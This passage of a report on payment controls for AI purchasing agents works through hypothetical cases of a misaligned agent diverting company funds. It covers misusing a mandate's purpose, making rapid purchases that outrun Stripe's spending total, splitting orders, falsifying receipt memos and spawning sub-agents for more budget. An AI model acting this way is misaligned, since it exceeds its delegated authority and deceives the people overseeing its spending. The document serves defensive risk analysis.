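The second and third layers separate setting a budget from spending it. An agent can sign purchases but can't widen its limits, as long as it can't use the key on the employee's device. If the company gave the agent control of that device, the agent might be able to sign its own instructions.

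The agent can still influence the limits in AP2, because it drafts the mandate that the user approves. AP2 requires a trusted screen to display the mandate, so the protection depends partly on whether the user reads and understands it.

### A purchase that fits everything except the purpose

Suppose a manager at the company approves an instruction that lets one agent spend up to $500 at one software reseller within seven days. The instruction describes the purchase as "help-desk software for the support team". The agent is misaligned and wants a web-scraping program for a project of its own. The same reseller sells one for $400.

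The agent requests a credential for $400 at the reseller. Visa confirms that the agent is registered, the instruction is approved, the amount is acceptable and the seller is the right one, then issues the credential. The agent buys the scraping program. The acquirer's request also shows $400 at that reseller, so Visa passes it to the issuer. The issuer approves it because the seller sells software, the purchase is under $500 and enough of the $2,000 monthly limit remains.

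The product description doesn't stop the purchase. Cybersource's credential request has optional fields for the product's name and quantity, which the agent fills in. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* treats descriptive details such as a product's name or brand as "informational context", and its automatic checks cover the amount and the recipient of the payment. After the purchase, the agent's platform can report the outcome. On Basis Theory's form for this, the platform itself fills in the field for whether the mandate is complete. Basis Theory passes the report to Visa, but Mastercard has no equivalent service to receive it.

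The company has lost $400, and the other nine agents could cause losses in the same way under their own instructions. If the instructions together allow as much spending as the cards do, the monthly maximum is still $20,000. Naming the sellers limits what the agents can buy, which may make diversion less attractive, but it doesn't lower that maximum.

A more precise instruction could have prevented the purchase. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* can restrict an agent to a list of permitted items as well as permitted sellers. If the manager had listed one help-desk product, buying the scraping program would have broken the rule. But the manager would have had to choose the product first, which may have been the agent's job.

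AP2 also requires the seller to sign the contents of the checkout. In this example, the signed record would presumably list the scraping program, whereas a card statement would show only the reseller's name and the $400 charge. An employee who compared the signed record with the manager's description would spot the problem.

The networks can't easily make this comparison themselves, because both formats limit what each company sees. AP2 shares the checkout mandate with the seller and the payment mandate with the companies that process the payment. This protects the buyer's privacy, but it means the seller is best placed to notice an odd purchase, and a seller has little reason to refuse a sale that appears valid.

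### What a signed instruction proves

The main criticism, made by Luitel (2026) in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, is that every record of a purchase can be accurate without anything connecting the charge to the user's task. In Luitel's example, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop has a valid order, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. The agent could pay because the user had approved general access to the account weeks earlier.

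Luitel proposes giving each task a reference number that every company involved would record. The agent's provider would turn the user's request into limits that other systems can check, and the shop would check them before completing the sale. Luitel thinks AP2 already meets some of these requirements but doesn't settle who bears the loss or how long each company must keep its evidence.

Mastercard says *Verifiable Intent* provides evidence that an agent acted within the scope its user delegated, which is a narrower claim than saying the agent served the user well. Users who want more control can use a mode in which they review the final basket and price before signing. Mastercard leaves dispute resolution outside the specification.

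This answer is reasonable for the shirt. A computer can easily check a rule against buying, so a task-specific mandate would have blocked the order. A mandate helps less with the help-desk software, where buying was allowed and only the choice of product was wrong. Luitel's stronger scheme would also let that purchase through unless the limits named the product. Reviewing the final basket would help, but the company would need people to do this for every purchase by all ten agents.

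After a purchase, signed records still help by making it harder for a provider to deny that its agent bought something, or for anyone to alter the instruction. A company could catch a misaligned agent sooner by comparing a sample of purchases with their instructions.

### How far the credentials are in use

Agent Pay has moved from pilots to wide availability in the United States. By Eco's account, Citi and US Bank customers could use it in September 2025, and all US Mastercard holders could by November 2025. Availability doesn't show how many people use it. *Verifiable Intent* is less mature and was still a version 0.1 draft in April 2026, a month after Mastercard published it. ATXP, which sells payment tools for agents, describes a pilot with the bank Santander in its own *Verifiable Intent*. In that pilot, completed in March 2026, an agent paid through Mastercard's network without a person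 present.

Visa's programme is open to developers, but they need Visa's approval to move from testing to real payments. To make adoption easier, Visa also offers a single connection that supports several agent-payment protocols, according to The Paypers' *Visa rolls out Intelligent Commerce Connect*. In early 2026, *SoK*, a survey of agent-payment security by Mao, Wang and colleagues, classed AP2 as a research proposal without a widely adopted reference implementation.

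Many agents pay with ordinary card details. In November 2026, JPMorgan Chase began blocking purchases by agents whose users had given them a card number, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. In October, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had said that the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them (Hong, 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*).

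JPMorgan's block targets the practice that agent credentials are meant to replace. A bank can enforce the block only when it recognizes that an agent is buying, which is difficult if the agent fills in the same checkout form as a person. Agents can also pay with a one-time virtual card from Stripe. According to PYMNTS, sellers complain that these count as commercial cards and cost more to accept. Some sellers may therefore prefer agent credentials to avoid the extra cost, whether or not the credentials make agents safer.

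## Which charges get past the check at purchase?

Spending limits and agent credentials apply when a purchase is authorized, but not when the seller later captures the payment. According to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*, a capture on an approved authorization always succeeds, regardless of spending controls or card status. If the company in the example freezes an agent's card on Tuesday, sellers that got approval on Monday can still collect.

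Some sellers can also collect more than the issuer approved, or collect without requesting approval. These charges belong to the last term of the exposure formula, the spending that the limit doesn't stop. Most depend on the seller's actions, and several occur mainly in trades such as hotels and air travel, which the example's category lock excludes. A misaligned agent can therefore do little with them on its own. The main exception is a delay in how Stripe adds up spending.

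### Captures above the approved amount

An over-capture lets a seller claim more than the approved amount without sending a second request. A restaurant can use one to add a tip after it has authorized the card, and an online grocer can use one when it replaces an item with a more expensive one. Only the seller can start an over-capture. According to Checkout.com's *Overcapture a payment* (2026), sellers that use the processor must ask it to enable the feature, and misuse can lead to fees from the card networks and more disputes.

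Visa's April 2024 rulebook (Visa, 2024) limits the percentage by which a charge can exceed the approved amount, depending on the type of seller. Checkout.com listed the same percentages in May 2026. The last column shows them applied to a purchase approved at $75.

| Type of seller | Largest permitted excess | Most it can charge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restaurants, bars, taxis, hairdressers and spas | 20% | $90.00 |
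| Hotels and cruise lines | 15% | $86.25 |
| Car rental | 15% or $75, whichever is greater | $150.00 |
| Other sellers, for purchases the buyer makes online or by phone | 15% | $86.25 |

Under Visa's rules, only a car-rental company can get approval for $75 and then charge $92, about 23% more, because it may add a flat $75 to a small bill.

The last row covers software bought online, so the example's sellers could charge $575 for an approved $500 purchase. The effect on monthly spending depends on timing, because Stripe counts both captures and outstanding authorizations as spending. If an agent makes four $500 purchases before any seller captures, all four can grow by 15%, bringing the month's total to $2,300, or $23,000 for ten agents. Over a year, that raises the ten agents' maximum from $240,000 to $276,000. If each capture arrives before the next purchase, the earlier increases count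 toward the limit, and only the last purchase can exceed it, by at most $75. The ten agents could then spend $20,750 in a month.

The extra money goes to the seller, so an agent gains nothing from it unless the agent wants that seller to have the money, for example because the agent controls the seller.

The company may be able to avoid over-captures through its choice of card. Visa requires the charge to match the approved amount for transactions within the European Economic Area, after a partial approval, and for "commercial payables" transactions on a Visa Purchasing card. Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025) require the charge to equal the approved amount if the seller marked its request as final, which Mastercard advises sellers to do when they already know the price. Checkout.com lists Mastercard over-captures only for US restaurants charging US-issued cards.

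The caps apply to sellers, but the buyer's issuer can't always enforce them in advance. Checkout.com's system rejects a capture above the permitted amount. If another processor let one through, Stripe's rule that captures always succeed suggests that the company would pay first and dispute the charge afterwards. Airwallex's *Handle Overcaptures* warns business customers that Airwallex must honour even permitted over-captures that exceed a spending limit or leave the customer's wallet with a negative balance.

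Two other differences between authorization and capture matter less here. For a purchase in a foreign currency, Stripe holds an amount based on the network's daily exchange rate, and the final charge may differ. At a US fuel pump, a $1 authorization request can lead to a much larger charge. Stripe holds $100 by default, and Visa treats the request as approval for up to $175 on most cards. However, a person has to be at the pump, and the example's category lock would decline the request.

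### Charges without an approval

A seller can also submit a charge that the issuer declined or never saw. Payment companies call this a forced capture. HCB, which provides Stripe cards to nonprofit organizations, gives the example of food sold on an aircraft without internet access. The terminal can't get approval during the flight, so the airline submits the charge without it.

The card's limits don't cap a forced capture. Stripe's *Create a test-mode force capture* lets a business simulate one for any amount. HCB says that it can't block forced captures and that they turn organizations' balances negative. According to Procurify's *Spending card (negative balance)*, Stripe deducts the money and sends it to the seller, and the customer has to spot and dispute any illegitimate charge. If a seller forced a $3,000 charge onto one of the example's cards after the agent had spent its $2,000, the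 month's total would be $5,000.

Network rules restrain sellers from doing this routinely. Visa requires a seller to get approval before completing a sale, with a few exceptions such as some transport fares and sales below a set amount, called the floor limit. A seller whose connection has failed may complete the sale first but must request approval within 24 hours, or four days for certain transport companies. An online software shop that forced through a declined charge would fit none of these exceptions and would probably lose a dispute. An agent with only a card number can't submit a forced capture, so it would need a willing seller.

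A physical card's chip and the shop's terminal can approve a sale below a set amount without contacting the issuer, so that people can pay when the terminal is offline. Mastercard requires the issuer to accept the charge when it arrives. A virtual card has no chip, so an agent that fills in checkout forms can't buy this way.

Enfuce, which processes card payments for issuers, approves parking and transit charges without strong authentication and leaves them out of its contactless counter, which determines when a cardholder must prove their identity. These exemptions are separate from spending limits, for which Enfuce has other counters. A customer can set a spending counter that covers every type of transaction.

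### When the network answers for the issuer

When an issuer's system fails or responds too slowly, the card network can approve or decline purchases in the issuer's place, so that people can keep using their cards. Mastercard calls this stand-in processing and requires it for all Mastercard programmes. An issuer can't set its stand-in limits below Mastercard's defaults, and it is liable for every purchase approved this way.

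These limits apply to the whole card programme, so they may not reflect the limits one customer has set on one card. According to Stripe, the network can approve a purchase that Stripe declined if Stripe times out or makes an error. Stripe advises the customer to treat the purchase as approved. Stripe doesn't hold any money for it, but the seller may still capture the amount. A business with a dedicated range of card numbers can configure how the network decides, which gives it some control over what happens in an outage.

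An agent that had already spent its $2,000 might therefore get another $500 purchase approved. If all ten agents did so once, total spending for the month would be $25,000. A long outage could allow more, up to the stand-in limits. But an agent can't normally cause an outage at the issuer, and it may not know that one is happening. It could keep retrying declined purchases in case an outage lets one through, but that would leave a long record of declines.

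A failure of the company's own approval server is less serious, because the card's limits still apply.

### Hotel bills and late charges

A hotel doesn't know at check-in how much a guest will spend. Stripe's *Payment capture strategies* explains that hotels often authorize a buffer for extras, while car-rental companies adjust the final charge for fuel, time or damage. If the first amount proves too small, the seller can send an incremental authorization, which is a request to add to the original amount. In Stripe's example, a hotel places a hold for $100 and later requests another $20 for room service. The company's server can decline the $20 without cancelling the $100 hold.

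Each addition needs approval, so the monthly limit should still apply, but the purchase limit is less certain to. If a hotel gets approval for $450 and then requests another $200, the example's $500 limit would block the increase only if the issuer checks the $650 total. The company's server receives the original amount and the increase, so it can check the total itself.

Visa also requires the seller to mark the first request as a genuine estimate and notify the cardholder that more requests may follow. The seller can't add anything to the first request or later ones for possible damage or theft, and can't use an estimate for a subscription. Incremental authorizations add little or nothing for the example's agents, because the category lock excludes hotels and car rental.

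Late captures affect a wider range of sellers. Stripe says captures normally arrive within 24 hours, though hotels, airlines and car-rental companies can take up to 31 days. Visa allows ten days for most purchases that a buyer makes online. Freezing a card after a suspicious purchase may therefore not stop that payment, even if the seller hasn't collected the money yet.

If a seller waits too long, Stripe releases the hold and returns the money to the company's balance, but the seller can still submit a late capture. If the released amount no longer counts towards the monthly limit, an agent could spend that $500 again, and the late capture would then bring its total to $2,500. Mastercard gives issuers some protection by treating an approval as worth zero after seven days for a final amount or 30 days for an estimate, so the issuer has grounds to send back a later charge.

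### Subscriptions that outlast the agent

When an agent subscribes to a service, the seller usually stores the card details and charges the card at each renewal. Every renewal needs a new approval, so the monthly limit still applies. Visa's 15% allowance for online purchases doesn't apply to renewals, because it covers only purchases that the cardholder initiates.

However, a subscription can renew when the agent isn't running. Suppose each of the ten agents in the example takes out subscriptions worth $2,000 a month, and the company then discovers the problem and shuts the agents down. The sellers could keep charging a total of $20,000 a month until someone cancelled the subscriptions or the cards. The months before detection in the exposure formula should therefore run until the company stops the payments, which may be after it stops the agents.

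Stripe permits recurring charges on expired cards, so a business that wants to stop them must cancel the card or deactivate the cardholder. Replacing the card may not stop them, because the card networks run updater services that can give sellers the new card details. Visa has a Stop Payment Service, in which participating issuers record a cardholder's instruction to stop a payment. That could let a company stop the charges for one unwanted subscription without cancelling a card that the agent needs for other work.

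Even after canceling the card, the company may still owe money under the subscription contract.

Free trials can delay the first sign of a subscription. A seller can check that a card is valid by sending a request for zero dollars. Stripe approves these requests by default if they pass basic security checks, and a company has to contact support to see them in its records. If an agent signs up for a trial this way, the company may have no card record of it until the first real charge, perhaps a month later. That charge needs approval, so the company can still decline it.

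### Purchases that arrive faster than the total updates

Stripe enforces a monthly limit by checking the total already spent on the card. It calculates this total on "a best-effort basis", and the total can lag behind purchases by up to 30 seconds.

Suppose an agent with its full $2,000 available makes eight $500 purchases before any of them appears in the total. Each is within the purchase limit and appears to fit within the monthly limit, so Stripe could approve all eight, and the agent would spend $4,000. If all ten agents did this, the company would spend $40,000 that month instead of at most $20,000. An agent could make more than eight purchases if the delay were longer or it bought faster.

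An agent could do this without any seller's cooperation. Software can also run several checkouts at once, which a person would find difficult. Even an aligned agent might do it by accident if it split a task into parts and bought something for each part at the same time.

The excess is also limited because Stripe declines further purchases until the next month once the total catches up. If the agents repeated the eight purchases every month, the yearly maximum would double to $480,000, but a sudden group of large purchases would be easy to find in the records. The delay doesn't weaken the $500 limit on each purchase, because Stripe can check that limit without knowing about other purchases.

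The company can close most of this gap if its approval server keeps its own total and adds each purchase upon approval. After four $500 purchases, the server would decline the fifth. It must update the total after each decision before making the next, or two simultaneous decisions could rely on the same outdated figure.

### Prepaid balances, single-use cards and disputes

A prefunded balance also limits rapid purchases. If the company in the example kept a $20,000 balance, its ten agents should run out of money at $20,000 instead of spending $40,000. This assumes that the balance updates faster than the spending total and that nobody tops it up in the meantime.

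However, sellers can sometimes collect more than the balance. Airwallex warns that over-captures can make a balance negative, Procurify warns that forced captures can, and HCB warns about both. The company would presumably have to cover the shortfall.

Single-use cards work well against repeated purchases and renewals. The first approval immediately uses up the card, so the second of the eight purchases should fail. The seller can still capture more than the approved amount on the first. Closing the card also may not stop a forced capture, because card status doesn't apply to captures. In the example, an agent's $500 single-use card could normally be charged at most $575 under Visa's rules, but a forced capture could take more.

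Disputes can recover some of the charges that get through, if someone notices them. Stripe's *Transactions that were incorrectly or defectively executed, belatedly executed or not executed* advises customers overcharged by a seller to ask the seller for a refund, and to consider a dispute if they suspect fraud or have problems with the goods. Stripe refunds only errors it caused, and the customer must report them within 13 months of the charge.

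An over-capture beyond the permitted amount should be easier to dispute than an unwanted purchase that the agent properly authorized. The company can show that the seller took more than the issuer approved. A simple program could compare the two amounts for every charge and flag differences each day, without judging whether the company wanted the product. Disputes would help much less with the eight rapid purchases, because the company's own agent made them and Stripe approved each one.

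## How well does a merchant-category lock hold?

A category lock relies on a code that comes from the seller's side and describes the seller's business, so it can't allow some of a seller's products and block others. In the running example, the lock's strength depends on whether sellers have the right codes and on what else they sell.

### Who assigns the code

The acquirer, or a company acting for it, assigns a seller's category code when the seller starts accepting cards. Visa (2025) tells acquirers to pick the code that best describes the seller's primary business, measured by annual sales. A seller with several lines of business can use a separate code for each or put everything under the code for its largest line. In one of Visa's examples, a shop that sells books, stationery, newspapers and music CDs gets the code for book stores, because books make up most of its sales. A buyer whose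 card works only at book stores could still buy CDs there.

The acquirer usually starts from the seller's own description of its business, which the acquirer is supposed to check. Fiserv's *Merchants Category Codes* says that the codes follow an international standard, but each acquirer can categorise sellers differently. Citi's *Merchant Category Codes* adds that some codes are valid only on some networks, and that the networks frequently add, drop or change codes. A software vendor could therefore fall inside or outside the example's lock, depending on its acquirer.

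A code can also go out of date as a seller's business changes. Visa can require corrections and strongly recommends that acquirers review their codes periodically.

### Broad sellers and marketplaces

The example's three allowed categories correspond to codes 5734 (software stores), 4816 (network services) and 7372 (programming). Under Visa's definition, a software store may also sell or lease computer hardware, so an agent could spend its $500 on a graphics card at one without leaving the category.

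Other codes are broader. Outside Europe, code 5818 covers any seller of digital goods with at least 25 million transactions a year. It shows that the seller is large and delivers electronically, but not whether it sells accounting software or films. Visa's direct-marketing codes similarly describe how a company sells, whatever the product.

A marketplace brings many retailers together on one website and handles their payments. If it sells several kinds of goods, Visa lets it use either a general marketplace code, 5262, which the example's lock would decline, or the code for its largest line. If a marketplace earned most of its money from software and used a software code, the agents could buy anything on the site, perhaps including gift cards. The card statement may show only the marketplace's name, so a reviewer might not learn which retailer got the money.

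### Sellers that join through a payment facilitator

A payment facilitator takes card payments for many small sellers under its own merchant account, so each seller doesn't have to arrange one with an acquirer. Visa requires the facilitator to evaluate every seller it signs up and assign the right category code, but the facilitator earns more by signing up sellers quickly. If a facilitator wants to recruit sellers in high-risk trades, Visa (2023) requires the acquirer to review the facilitator's checks and carry out formal oversight at least once a year, though many sellers could join between reviews.

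US enforcement cases show how badly such checks can fail at payment intermediaries. In March 2022, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Electronic Payment Systems, a processor it accused of knowingly opening 43 merchant accounts for fictitious businesses, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Enters Consent Agreement With Payment Processor for Opening Merchant Accounts* (2022). Court orders don't always fix the problem. In May 2026, the FTC announced that a court had imposed $6.5 million in sanctions on another processor and two of its executives for failing to follow a 2015 order meant to keep out fraudulent merchants, according to Sheppard Mullin's *FTC Obtains $6.5 Million Contempt Sanction Against Payment Processor*.

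In the example, a one-person shop that describes itself as a software developer could get a permitted code through a facilitator. So could an agent that managed to open its own merchant account. The lock would allow payments to either one, as it would to an established vendor.

### Wrong codes

Some sellers deliberately use a false code because banks would decline purchases under the true one. In 2021, a US court sentenced Hamid Akhavan to 30 months in prison and Ruben Weigand to 15 months for disguising more than $150 million of marijuana purchases. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Architects Of Fraudulent Scheme Sentenced For Processing Over $150 Million*, their group set up more than a dozen phony merchants that claimed to sell goods such as dog products and diving gear. The false categories included freight carriers, music stores and stenographic services.

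Payment intermediaries have also disguised their clients' business categories. Two former executives of Allied Wallet, a processor for online sellers, pleaded guilty in 2024 to a bank fraud conspiracy involving more than $150 million and over 100 sham merchant accounts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Plead Guilty to Bank Fraud Conspiracy Targeting Payment Card Industry* (2024) describes fake websites that appeared to sell household goods, and codes that hid businesses such as online gaming and payday lending.

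A misaligned agent wouldn't need to organize anything like this. Its position would be closer to that of a gambler whose bank blocks betting. The UK Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5720607*, a 2025 decision, concerns a customer who had turned on Chase's gambling block but still paid about £1,750 to a gambling-linked website, which had classified itself as a seller of digital goods. The ombudsman found that Chase had made no error in letting the payments through, because every bank's gambling block has this weakness. According to the decision, sellers that use the wrong code tend to do so because it lets customers get around the blocks. The Service's *DRN-2884531* reports that Monzo gave a customer the same explanation for payments made in 2020.

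The buyer may not get the money back either. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5822320*, Chase told another customer that it couldn't reverse similar payments through the card network, because he had authorized them. The company in the example would probably get the same answer about a purchase its own agent made.

There seems to be no published measurement of how often codes are wrong. The criminal cases show that large schemes can run for a while, but not what share of software sellers have a false code. For a misaligned agent, that share matters less than finding one such seller that offers what it wants.

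### The categories Ramp closes to agents

Ramp's *Limits & restrictions* lists 13 merchant category codes where its agent cards don't work. Visa classes the same 13 codes as "high integrity risk", so Ramp probably took its list from Visa. Visa applies this label to legal types of business that are more likely to process illegal sales without proper controls, and sorts them by potential harm.

| Visa's concern | Categories closed to Ramp's agent cards |
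| --- | --- |
| Harm to health, safety or wellbeing | Drug suppliers, pharmacies, adult content, dating services, betting |
| Financial harm | Computer network services, digital games, financial institutions, quasi-cash |
| Broken regulations or deceptive marketing | Securities brokers, outbound telemarketing, direct-marketing subscriptions, tobacco |

Quasi-cash means things that are easy to turn into cash, such as money orders and cryptocurrency. Blocking it, along with securities and betting, also makes it harder for an agent to turn a budget into money. But Visa designed the list to keep illegal sales out of its network. A list designed to stop agents from diverting money would, for example, put less emphasis on pharmacies and more on money transfers.

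Ramp is stricter than Visa in some respects. Within computer network services, Visa is concerned only about file-sharing sites that rent out online storage, but Ramp blocks the whole code, which also covers internet access and website maintenance. The company in the example allows this code as one of its three categories, but on Ramp its agents couldn't buy from a cloud seller that has it.

Ramp's published list also omits two codes that cover direct ways to move money, 4829 for money transfers and 6540 for loading stored-value cards. According to Visa, a cryptocurrency purchase must use one of four codes, depending on the type of transaction. These are two of the four, and Ramp blocks the other two. Ramp may stop such purchases in other ways, and customers can add their own restrictions.

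A list of high-risk codes is also weak because the sellers that Ramp most wants to block have the most reason to use a different code. Visa requires acquirers to register high-risk sellers and to check many of them more closely, so a seller that uses the correct code loses time and may lose its account.

### Allow-lists and block-lists

Ramp's 13 categories form a block-list, which permits everything it doesn't name. The example's three categories form an allow-list, which declines everything else. There are several hundred merchant codes, so the allow-list permits far fewer of them. It also declines any new code a network creates, whereas the block-list permits the code until someone adds it.

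An allow-list also stops more sellers that use false codes. In the marijuana case, the Justice Department named the categories freight, jewellery, stenography, department stores, music stores and cosmetics. All of these would pass Ramp's block-list, but none is among the three codes on the example's allow-list. The allow-list would also block the gambling site that posed as a seller of digital goods. Ramp's block-list would stop that site only if it had used the code for games, because the list omits Visa's three other digital-goods codes.

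An allow-list blocks some purchases the company wants. Under Visa's definitions, sellers of downloaded applications can have code 5817, and wholesalers of business software can have 5045. The example's list includes neither. After a few declined renewals, somebody would probably add both, and adding 5045 would also let the agents buy from computer hardware wholesalers. A company can limit such additions by checking which codes its existing suppliers use and adding only those.

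Ramp's *Virtual cards for AI agents* recommends an allow-list of categories or specific vendors to prevent purchases such as gift cards and goods from consumer marketplaces. Ramp's 13 categories are better understood as a minimum for all customers than as a lock suited to one agent's work.

### Locking a card to one seller

A merchant ID identifies a seller's account with its acquirer. Some UK banks let customers block a named merchant, and so does Stripe in a private preview. Chase didn't offer this when the ombudsman considered the first gambling complaint. The customer in that case said other banks had blocked the same website.

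Blocking one merchant ID works poorly against a seller that can get another. The FTC alleged that the companies behind several subscription apps repeatedly opened new payment accounts to avoid fraud monitoring, according to Subscription Insider's *FTC Subscription Case Puts Payment Processor Risk in Focus* (2026). A company that had blocked the old accounts would have needed to find and block each new one. A card that works only with one approved ID blocks new ones by default, but it may also decline legitimate charges, for example when a supplier changes its acquirer or uses separate IDs for different products.

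The company also needs to know whose ID it has approved. If the ID belongs to a marketplace, the agent can buy from any retailer on it. Locking the card to a payment facilitator's own ID could be similarly broad, unless the issuer also checks the individual seller's ID.

If the agent chooses the merchant for one of Ramp's single-merchant cards, the restriction does little to limit the agent, though it still helps against a stolen card number.

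| Lock on each of the ten cards | What the agents could still buy |
| --- | --- |
| Ramp's 13 blocked codes | Almost anything sold online outside those categories, including goods from marketplaces |
| The example's three allowed categories | Anything from a seller with one of the three codes, including hardware and sidelines |
| The same three plus 5817 and 5045 | The above, plus downloaded applications and wholesale computer equipment |
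| One seller that a person approved | Everything that seller offers |

None of these locks changes the $20,000 monthly maximum, but diverted money does less harm if it can buy only extra licences from one accounting-software vendor than if it can buy equipment or something close to cash.

### How well the locks work in practice

US government agencies can ask the banks that issue their purchase cards to block merchant categories such as casinos and cruise lines. The Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards* (2019) describes an audit in which inspectors at 20 agencies sampled 1,255 high-risk transactions from fiscal year 2017. Nearly 8% of them broke agency rules on prohibited or questionable merchants. The inspectors had picked purchases that looked likely to break a rule, so the rate across all purchases was probably much lower.

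Part of the problem was that agencies hadn't set the blocks. One agency left seven types of prohibited business open. But at the Environmental Protection Agency, inspectors found 20 purchases at merchants that the agency had blocked. The Congressional Research Service attributes these to technology that didn't work consistently. A wrong code, a forced capture, or a network approval during an outage could produce the same result. The company in the example can look for such failures by listing each month's charges from outside its three categories, which should produce an empty list if the lock works.

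Locks work better when sellers follow the rules, and best where an agent could most easily get cash. Visa usually bases a seller's code on its primary business, but it makes exceptions for the most direct routes to cash. Withdrawals at a cash machine have their own code. A shop that sells money orders or cryptocurrency must use a quasi-cash code for those sales, even if they are a small part of its business. An online seller that takes bets must use the betting code for all its transactions. The example's lock would therefore decline a cryptocurrency purchase from a software store that followed these rules. Visa's code for stored-value cards applies only to sellers whose primary business is selling or reloading them, so a software store that sells a few gift cards can keep its usual code.

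Some UK evidence suggests that most large sellers use the right code. After the country banned gambling with credit cards, credit-card spending under the betting code fell to a very low level at one major bank, according to the Gambling Commission's *Prohibition of gambling on credit cards*. The ban applied to gambling operators, so it tested their compliance more than the banks' blocks. The bank's figures would also exclude spending at any gambling site with a false code. The Paypers' *Mastercard and Visa linked to gambling sites scam* describes an investigation that found nine unlicensed sites offering Mastercard payments to UK customers. The five busiest drew about 4 million UK visits in three months.

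A category lock is still worth having because it takes only one line in the card's record and applies to every purchase without anyone's attention. To get cash, an agent has to find an unusual seller or buy something it can resell, and both take extra steps that somebody might notice.

### Checking the items

To find out what an agent bought, the company needs an itemized record. Card statements rarely provide one, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so reviewers rely on receipts and invoices. At the Department of Housing and Urban Development, auditors found inadequate documents for 47% of the purchases they considered questionable and couldn't determine what the cardholders had bought.

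Some sellers send item-level data with business-card payments, including product descriptions, quantities and unit prices. A program can compare this data with the agent's task and flag a graphics card on an invoice that should list only software. The data usually arrives with the capture, too late to stop the purchase, but it can reduce the exposure by helping someone notice a pattern sooner.

The company can require item-level data from its regular suppliers, though small sellers often can't provide it and a dishonest seller can falsify it. Receipts are a weaker substitute if they come from the agent. In Ramp's standard workflow, the agent that makes the purchase also handles the receipt, writes the memo and chooses the accounting category. A misaligned agent could describe a graphics card as a software licence, so the company should get the invoice directly from the seller.

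## Do limits hold when purchases are split or repeated?

An agent can get around a per-purchase limit with a split purchase, which divides one purchase into several so that each stays under the limit. Suppose one of the example's agents tries to buy 60 software licences that nobody at the company needs, at $30 each. The order comes to $1,800, so the $500 purchase limit blocks it. The agent then places four $450 orders for 15 licences each, and the issuer approves all four.

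The $2,000 monthly limit still holds, because it applies to the sum of the orders, which splitting doesn't change. The agent has $200 left for the rest of the month. Splitting gets around a limit on the total only if the issuer counts each card separately and the agent can get more cards.

| Limits in force | Most one agent can spend in 30 days | Most ten agents can spend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 per purchase, and the agent buys once a day | $15,000 | $150,000 |
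| $500 per purchase, and the agent buys once an hour | $360,000 | $3.6 million |
| $500 per purchase and four purchases a month | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| $500 per purchase and $2,000 a month for each agent | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| $500 per purchase and $2,000 a month for each card, with six cards per agent | $12,000 | $120,000 |

Few employees would place an order every hour for a month, as in the second row, but software can easily do it if the balance behind the cards is large enough.

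A velocity limit on the number of purchases also caps the total when the company combines it with a purchase limit, as in the third row. But a $20 purchase counts the same as a $500 one, so an agent that needed four $20 tools would have no purchases left that month. If the company raised the number to 30 to avoid this, the maximum would return to $15,000 per agent. A cap on the amount is usually better.

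The purchase limit still helps when a purchase is hard to divide. With a $500 limit, an agent can't buy an $1,800 program unless the seller accepts payment in parts. But software and cloud sellers often charge by the user, month or amount of credit, so these purchases are easy to split. The limit would block a $3,000 annual plan but allow the same service at $250 a month, which costs the same over a year.

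### Forty million dollars in orders below $10,000

The best-known recent case of splitting involved Jamie Petrone, who was director of finance and administration for the emergency medicine department at Yale's medical school. She could make and authorize certain purchases herself if they were below $10,000, but larger ones needed additional approval.

Beginning in 2013 or earlier, an employee of Yale's medical school used the school's money to order computers and other electronics from Yale's suppliers, or had her staff order them. She shipped them to a business in another state, which resold them and paid her. According to *Former Yale Med School Employee Pleads Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Connecticut, she split the purchases into orders below $10,000 and wrote on internal forms that the equipment was for specific needs, such as particular medical studies. Yale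 lost about $40,504,200.

Each order was below $10,000, so a loss of that size takes more than 4,050 orders, or about 39 a month if the scheme ran from January 2013 to August 2021. She may have been buying faster towards the end. Hartford Business Journal's *Yale worker charged in theft of more than $30M in hardware scheme* reports that she ordered $2.1 million of computer equipment between 27 May and 19 August 2021, which would take more than 210 orders in 12 weeks. Investigators were still examining those purchases when prosecutors charged her. According to the complaint, she admitted the scheme and estimated that about 90% of her purchases at Yale were fraudulent.

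Michigan Public (2022) reports that someone had raised a concern earlier, but Petrone said the department was updating its computers. The scheme ended after an anonymous tip in August 2021 that she was ordering "suspiciously high volumes of computer equipment". NPR (2022), citing court records, reports that she was also putting some of the packages in her own car. Yale's auditors then reviewed her purchase orders and emails and gave their findings to the police.

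A commentary on LexBlog argues that Yale shouldn't have needed a tip, only someone who could compare the totals with a sensible benchmark. The totals do look extraordinary, since the loss averages about $4.7 million a year for one department and the purchases included more than 8,000 tablets. But the earlier concern shows that noticing a strange total isn't enough. The reviewer also has to check the buyer's explanation, for example by asking the researchers running a study whether they received the tablets.

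Yale's threshold worked like the example's purchase limit, and no limit on total spending stopped her in time. If Yale had also capped her monthly spending at four times the threshold, the same ratio as in the example, she could have spent at most $40,000 a month. Over the same 104 months, that comes to about $4.2 million, roughly a tenth of the actual loss. If the example's ten agents diverted their full budgets for 104 months, the company would lose $2.08 million.

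The cap would also have had to cover her staff, because some of them placed orders for her. A separate $40,000 limit for each employee would have let her spend more by having more of them place orders. Similarly, an agent can spend more by starting more sub-agents if each has its own budget.

In October 2022, a judge sentenced Petrone to 109 months in prison and ordered full restitution, according to the IRS's *Former Yale Med School employee who stole 40 million dollars in electronics* (2022). She agreed to give up about $560,000 from a company account, six vehicles and the value of three houses. The prospect of prison presumably deters many employees from similar theft, but a misaligned agent may not care about any comparable punishment, and it has no property to forfeit. A company using AI agents therefore has more reason to rely on a limit that works in advance. Yale said it had since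 worked to find and correct gaps in its financial controls, according to Yale Daily News' *Former School of Medicine administrator pleads guilty to stealing $40 million*.

### Searching for split purchases

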